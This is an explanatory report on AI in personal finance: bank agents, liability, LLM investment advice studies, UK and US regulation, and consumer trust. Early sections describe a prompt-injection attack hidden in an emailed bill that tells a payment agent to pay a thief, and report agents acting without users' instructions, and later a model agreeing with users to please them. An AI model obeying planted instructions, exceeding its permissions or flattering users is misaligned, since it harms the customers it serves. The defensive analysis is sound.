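With a limit of £200 a day, that is £600 if Denise checks her account every three days and £6,000 if she checks once a month. The bank's ordinary software should enforce the limit, because an LLM can misread an instruction to stay under £200 or be prompted to ignore it. US bank examiners may also expect stricter controls where an agent could do more harm, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

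In an attack known as prompt injection, fraudsters can make an agent ignore its instructions because an LLM receives those instructions and the material it works on as the same kind of text. Denise's agent might open an emailed garage bill that contains a line in white type, invisible to her, saying that the garage has changed banks and the agent should pay a new account without asking. The agent cannot reliably tell that this line came from a thief. A rule that it may pay only people Denise has already approved would stop the payment, even if the LLM followed the hidden instruction.

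The agent could also ask her before each payment, but she will stop reading the requests if there are thirty a day. It should ask when

chance of a mistake × money she could not get back > cost of asking.

If one payment in a thousand is wrong and a moment of the customer's attention is worth 20p, the agent should ask her about payments above £200. If she could normally recover half the money from a wrong payment, the threshold rises to £400.

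Some of an agent's mistakes are harder to undo than they appear. Money moved into the wrong savings pot can be returned within minutes, but an instant payment to a stranger may be impossible to recover. If the agent moves £800 into savings the day before a customer's rent is due, returning the money a day later does not undo the missed rent.

### Why banks shut out outside agents

In October 2026, several large US banks restricted AI agents that their customers had brought in from other companies. *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank, set out its position on an earnings call on 13 October. On 22 October, Madison Mills of Axios wrote in *Scoop* (2026) that Bank of America and Citi were also restricting outside agents and that Morgan Stanley had begun to block them.

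The main reason was that customers were giving agents their own usernames and passwords. An agent that logs in this way looks to the bank like the customer and can do anything the customer can, including transfer money. Bank sources told Madison Mills that some agents had phoned call centres or appeared to act without the user's instructions. Many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions, and one executive said the bank struggled to distinguish an authorised agent from one that had broken in.

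Public evidence of harm is limited. The reports of agents acting on their own come from unnamed sources and give no number of cases or losses. Morgan Stanley says it has seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Rick Wurster, who runs the broker Charles Schwab, gets a daily report of blocked agents and says there are not many, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). Wurster's reasons for blocking them included control over "the experience" as well as over logins. Controlling who can log in protects a bank's customers, but keeping out an agent that would move their savings to a rival may also protect the bank's profits.

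Most banks are moving towards giving AI agents read-only access, which they already give to budgeting apps such as Quicken. An agent with this access can see balances and transactions but cannot move money. It could still leak what it sees if someone manipulates it. To let agents make payments safely, banks would need to give each one its own credential, which identifies the agent, lists what it may do and lets the customer cancel the agent's access without changing her password.

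### Who pays for an agent's mistake

If a customer has shared her login with an outside agent, she will probably bear the loss when it makes a payment it shouldn't have. A banking industry source quoted by Dunya News says that such a payment cannot count as unauthorised. Regulation E, the main US rule on consumers' electronic payments, limits a customer's losses only if a payment was unauthorised. A payment doesn't qualify if it was made by someone to whom she gave her access details, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. Under the official commentary, this applies even if the person went beyond what she allowed.

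| What happened | Who normally bears the loss at first |
|---|---|
| A thief steals her login, and she reports it within two business days | The bank, apart from up to $50 |
| The bank's own agent pays the wrong account | The bank |
| An outside agent with her login pays the wrong account | The customer |
| The same agent pays again after she has told the bank to stop accepting it | The bank |

Regulation E was written with people such as relatives and colleagues in mind, and it is not clear how it applies to AI agents. If an agent makes a payment that the customer disputes, a court might treat the company behind the agent as a person who had her login, or treat the agent as a tool she used to make the payment herself. She bears the loss in both cases, and although she could claim against the AI company, its terms of service may limit what it owes her. The outcome is less settled in cases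 of prompt injection, where a thief plants an instruction that the agent follows. The customer could argue that the thief made the payment, while the bank could answer that she gave her login to the agent that sent it.

Sheldon Mills says that UK firms remain responsible for the outcomes of systems they run themselves, even if they rely on somebody else's model, but that does not help a customer who uses her own agent.

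If the law made banks pay for outside agents' mistakes, they could refund customers quickly, but they would also have even more reason to block all agents while they can't tell them apart. The AI company is better placed to stop its agent from misreading a bill or following a thief's instructions. If each agent had its own credential, the records would show which agent sent a payment and what the customer had allowed. It would then be much easier to make the AI company pay when its agent did something the customer hadn't allowed.

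## AI financial advice: its quality and who answers for it

Many people now ask chatbots where to put their savings. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of adults in the United States and the UK said they used LLMs for financial guidance. That may already be more than the share who consult a human adviser.

### What good advice requires

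Personal financial advice must account for the client's goals, constraints and risk tolerance, and for the laws and taxes that apply to her, according to *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (Theerthala, 2025). Her constraints include her income, debts and how soon she will need the money. Regulators call advice suitable when it fits these facts taken together.

Risk tolerance is how much risk a client is willing to take. Capacity for loss is how much she could lose without giving up something she needs. Suppose a client has £10,000 and must keep £8,000 of it for a deposit on a flat next year. If she wants to be safe against a 40% fall in share prices, then

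largest share in stocks = (savings − amount she must keep) / (savings × fall in prices),

which is £2,000 / £4,000, or 50%. She may feel bold enough to put 90% in stocks, but a 40% fall would then cost her £3,600 and leave her £1,600 short of the deposit.

Sometimes the right advice is not to invest. If Denise uses her £5,000 to pay off the £1,200 on her credit card, she saves £288 a year in interest and has £3,800 left. If she spends £1,350 a month, £3,800 would last her less than three months, which is a common target for an emergency fund. A good adviser would probably tell her to clear the card and keep the rest in an easy-access account, however much risk she says she is willing to take.

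### Robo-advisers and language models

Robo-advisers were giving automated investment advice long before chatbots could. A typical one asks a few questions, scores each answer, and uses the total to pick one of a few ready-made portfolios, perhaps ranging from 20% to 100% in stocks. It then buys the funds and rebalances them, selling some of whatever has grown and buying more of the rest to restore the original mix.

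A robo-adviser that uses a fixed questionnaire always produces the same portfolio from the same answers. With six questions and five possible answers to each, there are 15,625 combinations, and the firm can check every one before launch. Nobody can do that for an LLM, which accepts any text. But a robo-adviser that doesn't ask about card debt cannot account for it, while an LLM can take in whatever a customer mentions and ask about what they leave out.

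Choukhmane and colleagues cite several studies in which robo-advisers improved people's financial decisions, though far fewer people took up robo-advisers than LLMs. Developers built robo-advisers to improve those decisions, but nobody optimised general-purpose LLMs to improve household finances, so there is no guarantee that their advice is good. For example, a model trained to please its users might simply agree with them.

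### Advice over a lifetime

Choukhmane and colleagues compared LLM advice with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save. In this theory, people try to keep their standard of living fairly steady, so they save while they earn and draw on those savings after losing a job and in retirement. They also hold more stocks when young, because decades of future wages cushion losses.

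The researchers asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to an LLM: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend or save, and one asking how to invest. They kept messages from 952 people after removing unusable responses. They simulated whole lives with random pay rises, job losses and market returns. At each age, their program chose a message written by someone whose age, income and employment were similar to the simulated person's, replaced the figures with the simulated person's own, and sent it to GPT-5.2. Another LLM query turned the reply into amounts to save and invest.

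The advice was mostly sound in outline. Nearly everyone who followed it had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas many of the real respondents had little at any age. Nearly everyone who followed the advice also held stocks, mainly through diversified funds rather than single companies or cryptocurrency, and the share in stocks fell after 45. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

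The details of the advice were worse. GPT-5.2 tended to use round numbers and fixed withdrawal rules, and it advised retired people to spend too little of their savings. After a job loss, it recommended sharp spending cuts even to people with enough savings to avoid them. It also let portfolios drift with the market, whereas a basic robo-adviser rebalances them automatically. A carefully structured message that set out the person's finances and mentioned life-cycle planning produced steadier spending, but the model still did not rebalance portfolios.

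The advice also depended on who asked. Average simulated wealth at 60 was about 5% higher when the messages came from men, people with high financial literacy, or people who had asked AI about money before. To investigate the difference between men and women, the researchers added a line such as "I am a man" to messages that did not reveal the writer's sex. About two thirds of the gap in recommended diversified stock holdings came from what men and women wrote, and the rest came from the label alone. The model recommended more stocks when the same message was labelled as a man's. Labels for race made almost no difference.

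A better model could remove the effect of the label. The other two thirds would be harder to remove, because a person who doesn't know that her pension matters will not mention it. Asking everyone the same opening questions, as robo-advisers already do, would narrow that gap.

The study simulates people who follow the advice every year, and it leaves out insurance, housing and debt management, which is where Denise would go wrong. When Theerthala sorted about 19,000 money questions from Reddit, 27% concerned debt and credit and only 16% investing. Reddit users may ask different things from chatbot users, who told Choukhmane and colleagues that they mostly wanted help with spending, saving and investing. Still, good results on how to divide a portfolio are weak evidence of good advice for someone with a loan she can't repay.

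### One answer with too much influence

Advisers usually ask clients how much risk they are willing to take, but people do not answer consistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a US survey that asked the same people this question in 2007 and again in 2009, with four possible answers from "substantial" risk to none. The second time, 41% chose a different answer.

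The researchers built profiles of 800 of these households and asked seven LLMs what percentage of each household's financial assets to hold in stocks. Each household appeared twice with otherwise identical facts, once with the person's 2007 risk answer and once with their 2009 answer. To measure the models' randomness, they also sent identical requests twice for 200 of the households. The table gives the average change in the recommended stock share, in percentage points.

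| Model | When the person's answer had changed | When the request was identical |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

For a client with £10,000, a 32-percentage-point change moves £3,200 into or out of the stock market. The swings were largest for people under 40. In another test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any of 100 clients who rated their willingness to take risk at 0 out of 10, whatever their age or wealth.

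Some of the movement is justified, since people's attitudes do change and the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews. But average willingness to take risk barely shifted over those years, and the results were similar for 171 people in Germany and Switzerland who answered a risk question twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between.

An adviser can correct for a noisy answer, as a lender does for a noisy credit score, by pulling it towards what the client's other details predict. The researchers estimate that a one-level change in the answer should shift the adviser's view of the client's true attitude by only about a third of a level, which would make the swings 2.4 to 3.3 times smaller. They assumed that a model's response when told the answer is very reliable shows the model's standard for how attitude should affect advice. The calculation therefore measures whether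 a model's advice is consistent with that standard, not whether the advice is right.

Bakshi and colleagues told the models that the answer was unreliable. This made some of them more consistent, but they then relied more on age and moved cautious clients towards a standard mix. For clients who had said they were unwilling to take any risk, the recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22%. If stock prices fell 40%, such a client with £10,000 would lose £880 instead of £160. She might well be better off with some stocks over 30 years. A human adviser could make that case and let her refuse, whereas a hidden line in the chatbot's instructions changes her portfolio without giving her that choice.

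Asking the client a clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test, when a client gave an answer that she then corrected, one such question cut the resulting swing in the advice from 33.5 points to 1.9. The advice still changed when the client confirmed that her attitude had changed. However, the researchers wrote the clients' replies themselves, and a real client may be as inconsistent the second time as the first.

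### Which facts the models use

If AI advice depends so heavily on a client's answer about risk, it may give too little weight to other facts about the client. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients with varied ages, incomes, savings, timescales and attitudes to risk. They asked GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 to build each client a portfolio from 20 investment products. They then trained simpler models to predict the recommendations from the clients' traits, to see how much each trait contributed.

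In most of the models, stated risk tolerance carried between 57% and 88% of the predictive weight, and income carried very little. The researchers measured this concentration by adding the squares of each trait's share of the weight, which gives 0.2 if five traits matter equally and 1 if a single trait decides everything. GPT-4o scored 0.78 on how much to put in stocks. The full GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly, so newer models may be improving.

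Ross and Lo object that no suitable rule could depend almost entirely on one answer, though they don't claim to know the right portfolio for any of these clients. Their objection is convincing for capacity for loss, because a model that gives little weight to income or timescale will recommend much the same portfolio to two clients who are equally willing to take risks, even if one has a secure pension and the other needs the money next year. It is less convincing as a general criticism, since attitude to risk should have a large effect on how much someone holds in stocks.

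The finding seems to conflict with the sensible age pattern in Choukhmane and colleagues' simulations. One likely reason is that the simulations stated every invented client's risk tolerance, while people writing in their own words often leave it out, so the model has to rely on something else.

Ross and Lo also let the models search the web. This made the portfolios more diversified, but those from the GPT-5.4 family also became more similar across clients, which Ross and Lo count as a loss of personalisation. That may matter little if the models are converging on cheap, broad funds that suit most people, but it may matter a good deal if they are converging on whatever products the search results promote.

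### Correcting mistaken beliefs

Mistaken ideas about money can lead people to sell in a panic, invest everything in one company or avoid stocks altogether. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) reports three preregistered studies that tested whether conversations with an LLM could change such ideas.

In the first study, participants discussed the misconception they held most strongly and a neutral statement with no right answer. On a scale from −100 to 100, belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in the neutral statement, and the change was still there ten days later. On average, participants ended up unsure about the misconception rather than rejecting it.

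An ordinary chat may not do the same, because the effect in the second study depended on the LLM's instructions. When researchers told the LLM to correct the misconception, belief fell by about 49 points compared with people who did an unrelated task. When they told it only to discuss the misconception, average belief did not change, but 27.6% of that group became noticeably more convinced of their mistake, compared with 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task. Writing down reasons for the belief also hardened it, though less often.

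The model may be part of the cause. The researchers asked GPT-4o five times whether it agreed with each of ten common misconceptions, and its answers to some ranged from agreement to disagreement. It could therefore have endorsed a participant's mistaken idea. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may be more consistent, but people who ask a chatbot about money rarely start by asking it to challenge their views.

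The level of the explanation also mattered. In the third study, arguments matched to the participant's financial knowledge reduced belief by 54 points. Simpler arguments reduced it by about 29 points less, and participants found them less convincing. More advanced arguments worked about as well as matched ones. A service that pitches its explanations below its users' level of knowledge to be accessible could lose much of the benefit.

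The studies measured what people believed, not what they did with their money. Someone may agree that panic selling is a mistake and still sell when prices drop by a third. An LLM that can persuade people to drop a false belief can presumably also persuade them to buy a product, so it matters who writes its instructions.

### Mistakes about tax and allowances

A question about a tax allowance has a correct answer, whereas several different portfolios can be reasonable for the same investor. In November 2025 Which?, a British consumer organisation, published a test of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity on 40 consumer questions. Perplexity scored highest, with 71%, and Meta AI lowest, with 55%.

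The consumer group Which? put a deliberate mistake in one question, asking how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000. The most a person can put into these tax-free accounts each year is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the rules. When asked about tax refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity listed the government's free service alongside companies that charge for making a claim.

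All of these products have changed since they were tested in autumn 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the tools people use now. Tax rules still change after a model's training ends, however. Days after the test came out, the government announced that from April 2027 savers under 65 could put only £12,000 of the £20,000 into cash. A model that relies on memory would miss such a change, while one that looks up the government's page should get it right. Spotting a false assumption in a question is a separate skill, which a bank can test by planting errors in questions, as Which? did.

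### Compared with whom?

A good human adviser would do better than a chatbot on several of these tests, but few people have one. Suppose an adviser charges £150 an hour and needs six hours for a new client. The £900 fee is 0.18% of a £500,000 pension but 18% of Denise's £5,000, so she will reasonably decide to go without an adviser.

People who pay for financial advice don't always get good advice. Choukhmane and colleagues cite evidence that human advice can be poor, that some advisers are guilty of misconduct, and that some have conflicts of interest. For example, an adviser who earns commission on a fund has a reason to recommend it. Popular personal finance books are cheaper but often contain fallacies.

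Bakshi and colleagues cite one study in which an LLM adjusted its advice to clients' stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers did, and another in which advisers often gave similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. An adviser who barely reacts to what clients say will give consistent advice from one meeting to the next, but won't tailor it much to each client.

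A chatbot is probably better than no advice on questions where the answer is much the same for everybody, such as whether to build up savings before buying shares in one company. It is riskier when the answer depends on something the user hasn't mentioned. Conflicts of interest may also affect a chatbot's advice. Mills warns of referral arrangements and paid placement, and a company that earns a fee when Denise opens an investment account has little reason to make its chatbot mention her credit card.

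### The adviser's duty and the chatbot's lack of one

In the UK, an authorised adviser must find out about a client's finances, aims, experience and ability to bear losses before recommending a suitable investment. The same rules apply to robo-advisers that make personal recommendations. If the advice was unsuitable, the client can complain to the firm and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. If the firm has gone bust, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay. Clients have no claim if their investments were suitable but fell with the market.

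Now suppose Denise invests all £5,000 without mentioning her card debt. An adviser has a duty to ask about debts, so she could complain if he hadn't. Neither a general-purpose chatbot nor the company behind it has that duty. She could try to sue the company under contract or consumer law, but its terms may limit what it owes her, and few people would go to court over a few hundred pounds.

| Source of advice in the UK | What it must establish about the customer | What she can do if the advice was bad |
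|---|---|---|
| Authorised adviser or robo-adviser | Her finances, aims, experience and capacity for loss | Complain to the firm, then to the ombudsman |
| Targeted support from an authorised firm | That she belongs to a group the suggestion suits | Complain to the firm, then to the ombudsman |
| General-purpose chatbot | Nothing | Try to sue the company |

The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). A bank that builds an advice service on another company's LLM is responsible for what the service recommends, but nobody is responsible for the answer when a consumer asks the same LLM the same question in its maker's own app.

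Many customers do not know that they would have no formal route to redress if they took investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. Only 40% recognised this in an FCA-commissioned survey of 5,026 people in April 2026. In a separate survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying them, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated.

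In the United States, a registered investment adviser has a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to act in the client's interest. Brokers who recommend investments to ordinary customers must follow a similar rule called Regulation Best Interest. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of giving paid advice about securities. It exempts publishers, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied the exemption to newsletters that gave every reader the same advice.

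A chatbot that adapts its answer to Denise's age and savings is hard to describe as a newsletter. But a company that sells one subscription for many uses, from recipes to computer code, can argue that it isn't in the business of advising on securities. How the Act applies to such a company is unsettled. In June 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission withdrew a proposed rule on conflicts of interest in technology that steers investors, but the rule would have covered only brokers and registered advisers. Americans also have no free ombudsman for investment complaints. Disputes with brokers usually go to arbitration, and chatbot users would have to bring their own claims.

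### Whether to move the perimeter

Mills recommended in July 2026 that the FCA review general-purpose LLMs within three to six months. The review would cover how people use them for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm results, and how current law applies. The FCA would then change its guidance, ask the government to change which activities the FCA regulates, or make no change. Retail Banker International reports that an AI adoption plan for UK financial services also proposes that the FCA examine advice-style answers from these models.

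UK rules on investment advice apply to recommendations about particular investments, given by way of business. Within a single reply, a chatbot can go from "put some of your savings into shares", which is too general to count, to "buy this fund", which may count. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), Gareth Fatchett, a financial services lawyer, argues that the FCA's view that chatbot users are not receiving regulated advice deserves serious scrutiny. *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* (Hughes, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords have also pressed the regulator on whether to bring platforms such as ChatGPT within its rules.

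The FCA has so far taken a milder approach. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reports a speech on 19 October in which Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, acknowledged that the technology can "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". She asked AI companies for clear and consistent disclaimers but set no deadline. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026), published three days later, reports that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not push for new legislation. That makes it harder to see how the FCA would get the extra powers that Mills wanted in the longer term.

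A disclaimer can correct a false belief about redress, but it doesn't improve the advice, and Denise would still not hear about her card. Supporters of wider regulation say that a company whose product does an adviser's job should accept an adviser's duties, and that the risk of having to pay compensation would give the company a reason to ask about debts.

The best argument against holding companies liable for their chatbots' financial advice is that they might stop offering it. If one unsuitable answer could lead to a claim, the cheapest response is to make the chatbot refuse questions about money. This would mostly hurt people who can't afford an adviser, who would lose a source of help that is often right. Regulators would also struggle to say when a conversation had become financial advice. For example, a conversation about moving in with a partner can touch on rent, savings and pensions.

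Mills points to one intermediate option, the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can subject a particular activity to rules without requiring full authorisation. The government could use it to require a chatbot to ask about debts, emergency savings and timescale before it names an investment. The evidence on clarifying questions suggests such a rule could improve advice at little cost, and the FCA could check compliance with a few hundred test conversations. The rule would not give customers redress for an unsuitable answer unless it also created a right to redress.

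### Targeted support

Authorised firms in the UK have long avoided saying anything that might count as personal advice, because a full suitability assessment costs too much for small sums. Under targeted support, which began in April 2026, a firm can instead define a group of customers with shared characteristics, work out an investment or pension suggestion that suits the group, and offer it to its members.

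Denise's bank could define a group of customers who have held over £10,000 in cash for two years, have no expensive debt and don't expect to need the money soon, and suggest a diversified fund to all of them. The debt condition would exclude Denise, protecting her from a suggestion that a careless chatbot might make. But if her card is with another lender, the bank could miss the debt unless it asked.

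Mills contrasts these group suggestions with chatbot answers, which can draw on an individual's own prompts and data. The regulated bank offers the less personal service, while the unregulated chatbot can discuss Denise's debts, her hours at the care home and her plans for a family. This gives people a reason to prefer the chatbot, even though its provider owes them fewer duties. Targeted support is also less useful to anyone in unusual circumstances, because a suggestion designed for a group may not fit them.

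### A public service

Mills also proposes a free AI service for financial information and guidance. The FCA would bring together the Treasury, consumer groups, firms and the Money and Pensions Service, a public body that already provides free guidance. The service could explain pensions and savings, direct people to debt advice, help them seek redress and warn them about scams. The review leaves open whether a public body would build it, an outside company would supply it, or the industry would run it under public-interest governance.

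The main argument for a public AI advice service is that the best commercial models may end up behind subscriptions, which the people who most need help with money are least able to afford, or in products that earn money from what they recommend. A public service would have no reason to favour one fund over another. Its designers could also use existing kinds of model to build in what the research recommends: a fixed set of opening questions, a check on surprising answers, explanations at the user's level, and an instruction to challenge mistaken beliefs.

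People might not use the government-backed service, however, because they already have a chatbot open for other things and would need a reason to switch to a separate site when they have a question. Its advice could also become too cautious if every controversial answer risked a political row. Mills describes the service as information, guidance and support, so its users might have no more claim to compensation than ChatGPT's users do, unless its founders decided otherwise.

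EconoTimes reports that the FCA is working six of Mills's seven recommendations into its existing plans, but does not name the seventh. If the public service goes ahead, the partners will have to agree on who pays when it makes a mistake, because a project with a dozen sponsors can easily leave a customer with nobody to complain to.

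## How customers come to trust or distrust AI in finance

Trust is a customer's belief that a system will serve her well, and trustworthiness is whether it does. When the two don't match, she may act on bad advice from a chatbot she trusts or miss out on good advice from one she distrusts. Researchers also distinguish trust from reliance, which is whether she acts on what the system recommends. People sometimes follow advice they doubt, or believe advice and don't act on it.

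Suppose a money app sends Denise 100 suggestions, 85 of them right. She gains £20 by following a right one and loses £300 by following a wrong one.

| What Denise does | Right suggestions followed | Wrong suggestions followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all of them | 85 | 15 | −£2,800 |
| Follows 80 at random | 68 | 12 | −£2,240 |
| Follows 80 after spotting most of the mistakes | 78 | 2 | +£960 |
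| Ignores the app | 0 | 0 | £0 |

Denise does best to ignore the app unless she can spot its mistakes, even though it is right 85% of the time. If a wrong suggestion cost her only £50, she would gain £950 by following every suggestion. So people can have good reason to refuse an accurate system when its rare mistakes are expensive, and trusting it more would not always make them better off.

### What British consumers say they would use

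The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* (2026), an online survey of 5,026 people with a bank account, provides the most detailed British evidence. The research firm Yonder ran the survey in April for the Mills review. Each person read about one of five possible AI services, in three versions with increasing autonomy. The table gives the share who said they would definitely or probably use each version.

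| | AI recommends | AI acts with permission each time | AI acts alone within set goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| Aged 18–24 | 49% | 40% | 27% |
| Aged 35–44 | 46% | 40% | 28% |
| Aged 55–64 | 29% | 24% | 14% |
| Aged 75 and over | 17% | 14% | 7% |
| Income under £15,000 | 25% | 21% | 14% |
| Income £100,000 or more | 48% | 37% | 25% |
| Financially vulnerable | 46% | 35% | 28% |
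| Service: moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| Service: switching products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Service: managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Service: borrowing | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Service: saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |

Mills's statement that one in five UK adults is open to AI making decisions for them is based on the 20% figure for AI acting alone. The FCA equates this with 11 million people. Only 4% said they would definitely use such a service, while 41% said they definitely would not. Respondents all read the versions in the same order, so the last may have seemed more extreme by comparison.

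Mills describes demand as strongest for debt advice, pensions and investments. Current use fits this, since nearly half of the small group who had sought debt advice had used AI. But among possible future services, insurance was the most popular, and borrowing and investing were about average.

In the same survey, 26% of people consider general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT a reliable source of financial information or advice, and 36% consider them unreliable. Trust also depends on the task. While 57% trust AI tools to explain things clearly, only 16% trust them to avoid misleading information and 15% to handle personal data responsibly.

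Among people who already use AI for their finances, 41% mistakenly thought they could make a formal complaint or go to the ombudsman about a general-purpose chatbot's investment advice, compared with 21% of everyone surveyed. However, most users said they check what AI tells them. Depending on the product they were shopping for, 62% to 80% compared its advice with other sources, and a quarter or fewer said they followed its suggestion.

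FCA researchers also ran eight focus groups in London and Leeds in March 2026. According to Mills, participants welcomed AI help with understanding and comparing products but wanted to make the final decision themselves. They became less comfortable as the stakes rose or when they had to share data. Some of their distrust was directed at financial institutions and their motives, so a more accurate model would not remove it. Many assumed that safeguards already existed. Eight groups are too few to show how common these views are, and participants' opinions were often tentative or contradictory.

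### How Americans answer similar questions

Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) covered 4,073 US adults in September and October 2025. Most (62%) were comfortable with AI that flags possible fraud and freezes accounts if needed. Only 35% were comfortable with a chatbot that can access their account and fix a billing problem, 33% with AI that sets their interest rate, and 20% with AI that approves or refuses mortgages.

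People who had encountered these systems were less hostile. Of those who knew they had received an automated credit decision, 37% felt positive about it and 34% negative, although some were presumably pleased because they got the credit. Views of fraud alerts were far more favourable, with 70% positive and 12% negative. In the survey's figures, negative views outnumbered positive ones only for chatbots, although the report's closing summary describes most encounters with AI as negative.

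Such answers are sensitive to wording. Moving money between accounts was the least popular service in the British survey, but Americans accepted it most readily of five things an agent might do without asking. The American question mentioned avoiding fees, which may explain the difference.

### Advice that sounds expert

In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) tested how much the writing style and stated source of financial advice each affect trust. They devised eight money problems on topics such as card debt, emergency savings and long-term investing, and GPT-5.3 Instant wrote a neutral, analytical answer to each. The researchers then rewrote each answer twice, once in the measured voice of a financial planner and once in the chatty voice of an online forum, keeping the same facts and recommendation.

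Each of 285 US adults rated four answers. About a third saw the correct source named above each answer, a third saw no source, and a third saw a false one. Participants then ranked all three styles for a new problem.

Among participants, 47.4% ranked the planner's style first, 29.1% the forum's and 23.5% the AI's. The order was the same when the answers had no labels. Planner-style answers scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than AI-style ones for clarity and fit, and raised fewer worries about harm. An "expert" label made the source seem more knowledgeable, whatever the style. Only 7% of participants said the named source had influenced their ranking.

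Participants' ratings of an answer's clarity, overall quality and other features were closely correlated with their trust in it. But they gave all these ratings at the same time, so anyone who liked an answer could have rated it higher on everything. They were also judging answers to a fictional person's problem, with none of their own money at stake, and three quarters of them already used AI regularly.

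Every version of an answer made the same recommendation, so the experiment could not test whether people can tell good advice from bad. It does show that a company could make its chatbot more persuasive by changing only its tone. This is a concern because Choukhmane and colleagues found that LLM advice tends to be broadly sound but weaker in its details, which a reader impressed by the tone may not check.

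### After people see a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people are less likely to rely on a statistical model after watching it make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 people predicted how well MBA students had performed. Some of them first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own next ten predictions or on the model's. Those who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, even though it would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. In most of the experiments, this was true even of people who had seen the model beat them.

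People who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.70. Those who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in the model at 2.49 and in themselves at 2.60. Seeing their own predictions fail did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the opposite tendency. Their participants estimated something, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. The usual measure in such studies is

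weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

People gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The weight is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves their estimate, so someone who revises an estimate from 70 kg to 76 kg after advice of 80 kg gives the advice a weight of 0.6. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among experienced forecasters, who were less accurate as a result.

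Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, a summary of this research, reports one explanation for the conflict: people may accept algorithms for decisions about others but resist them for decisions about themselves. The confidence ratings suggest another, because people started with more confidence in the model than in themselves and lost it when they saw the model's errors.

People may care about other things more than accuracy. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article, reports that people often preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker, and that they responded more to what each choice would cost or gain them than to which was more accurate. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people divided about equally between the two. Many switched to the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their minds.

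Managing savings is very different from predicting students' results, because a customer may mistake an ordinary loss for an error. Suppose a sound portfolio gains value in seven years out of ten, and each year is independent of the others. A new customer has a 66% chance of at least one losing year in the first three (1 − 0.7³), and may blame the software for it. In lending, by contrast, a wrongly refused applicant never finds out that she would have repaid, so the error may not affect her trust at all.

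### Disclosure and control

In the Consumer Reports survey, 92% of respondents agreed that they want to know when a firm uses AI. A large majority in the *Consumer Lending Radar Survey 2026*, by the consultancy PwC, said they would trust a lender more if it disclosed its use of AI upfront. But respondents were predicting their own reactions, and someone who has just learned that AI refused her a loan may feel differently.

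In Kapadia and colleagues' experiment, labelling an answer as AI-generated had no clear effect on trust compared with giving no label. The sample was small enough to miss a modest effect, and readers familiar with chatbots may have guessed the source from the style. Readers were also free to ignore the advice, so the result may not apply to credit decisions.

Giving people some control over a model's predictions had a much larger effect on whether they used it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to predict school students' maths results and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. The model was chosen by 32% of people who would have to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points. Those who could make adjustments changed the predictions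 by less than 5 points on average, and were more accurate than the group that could not. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment made no difference to how many people chose the model.

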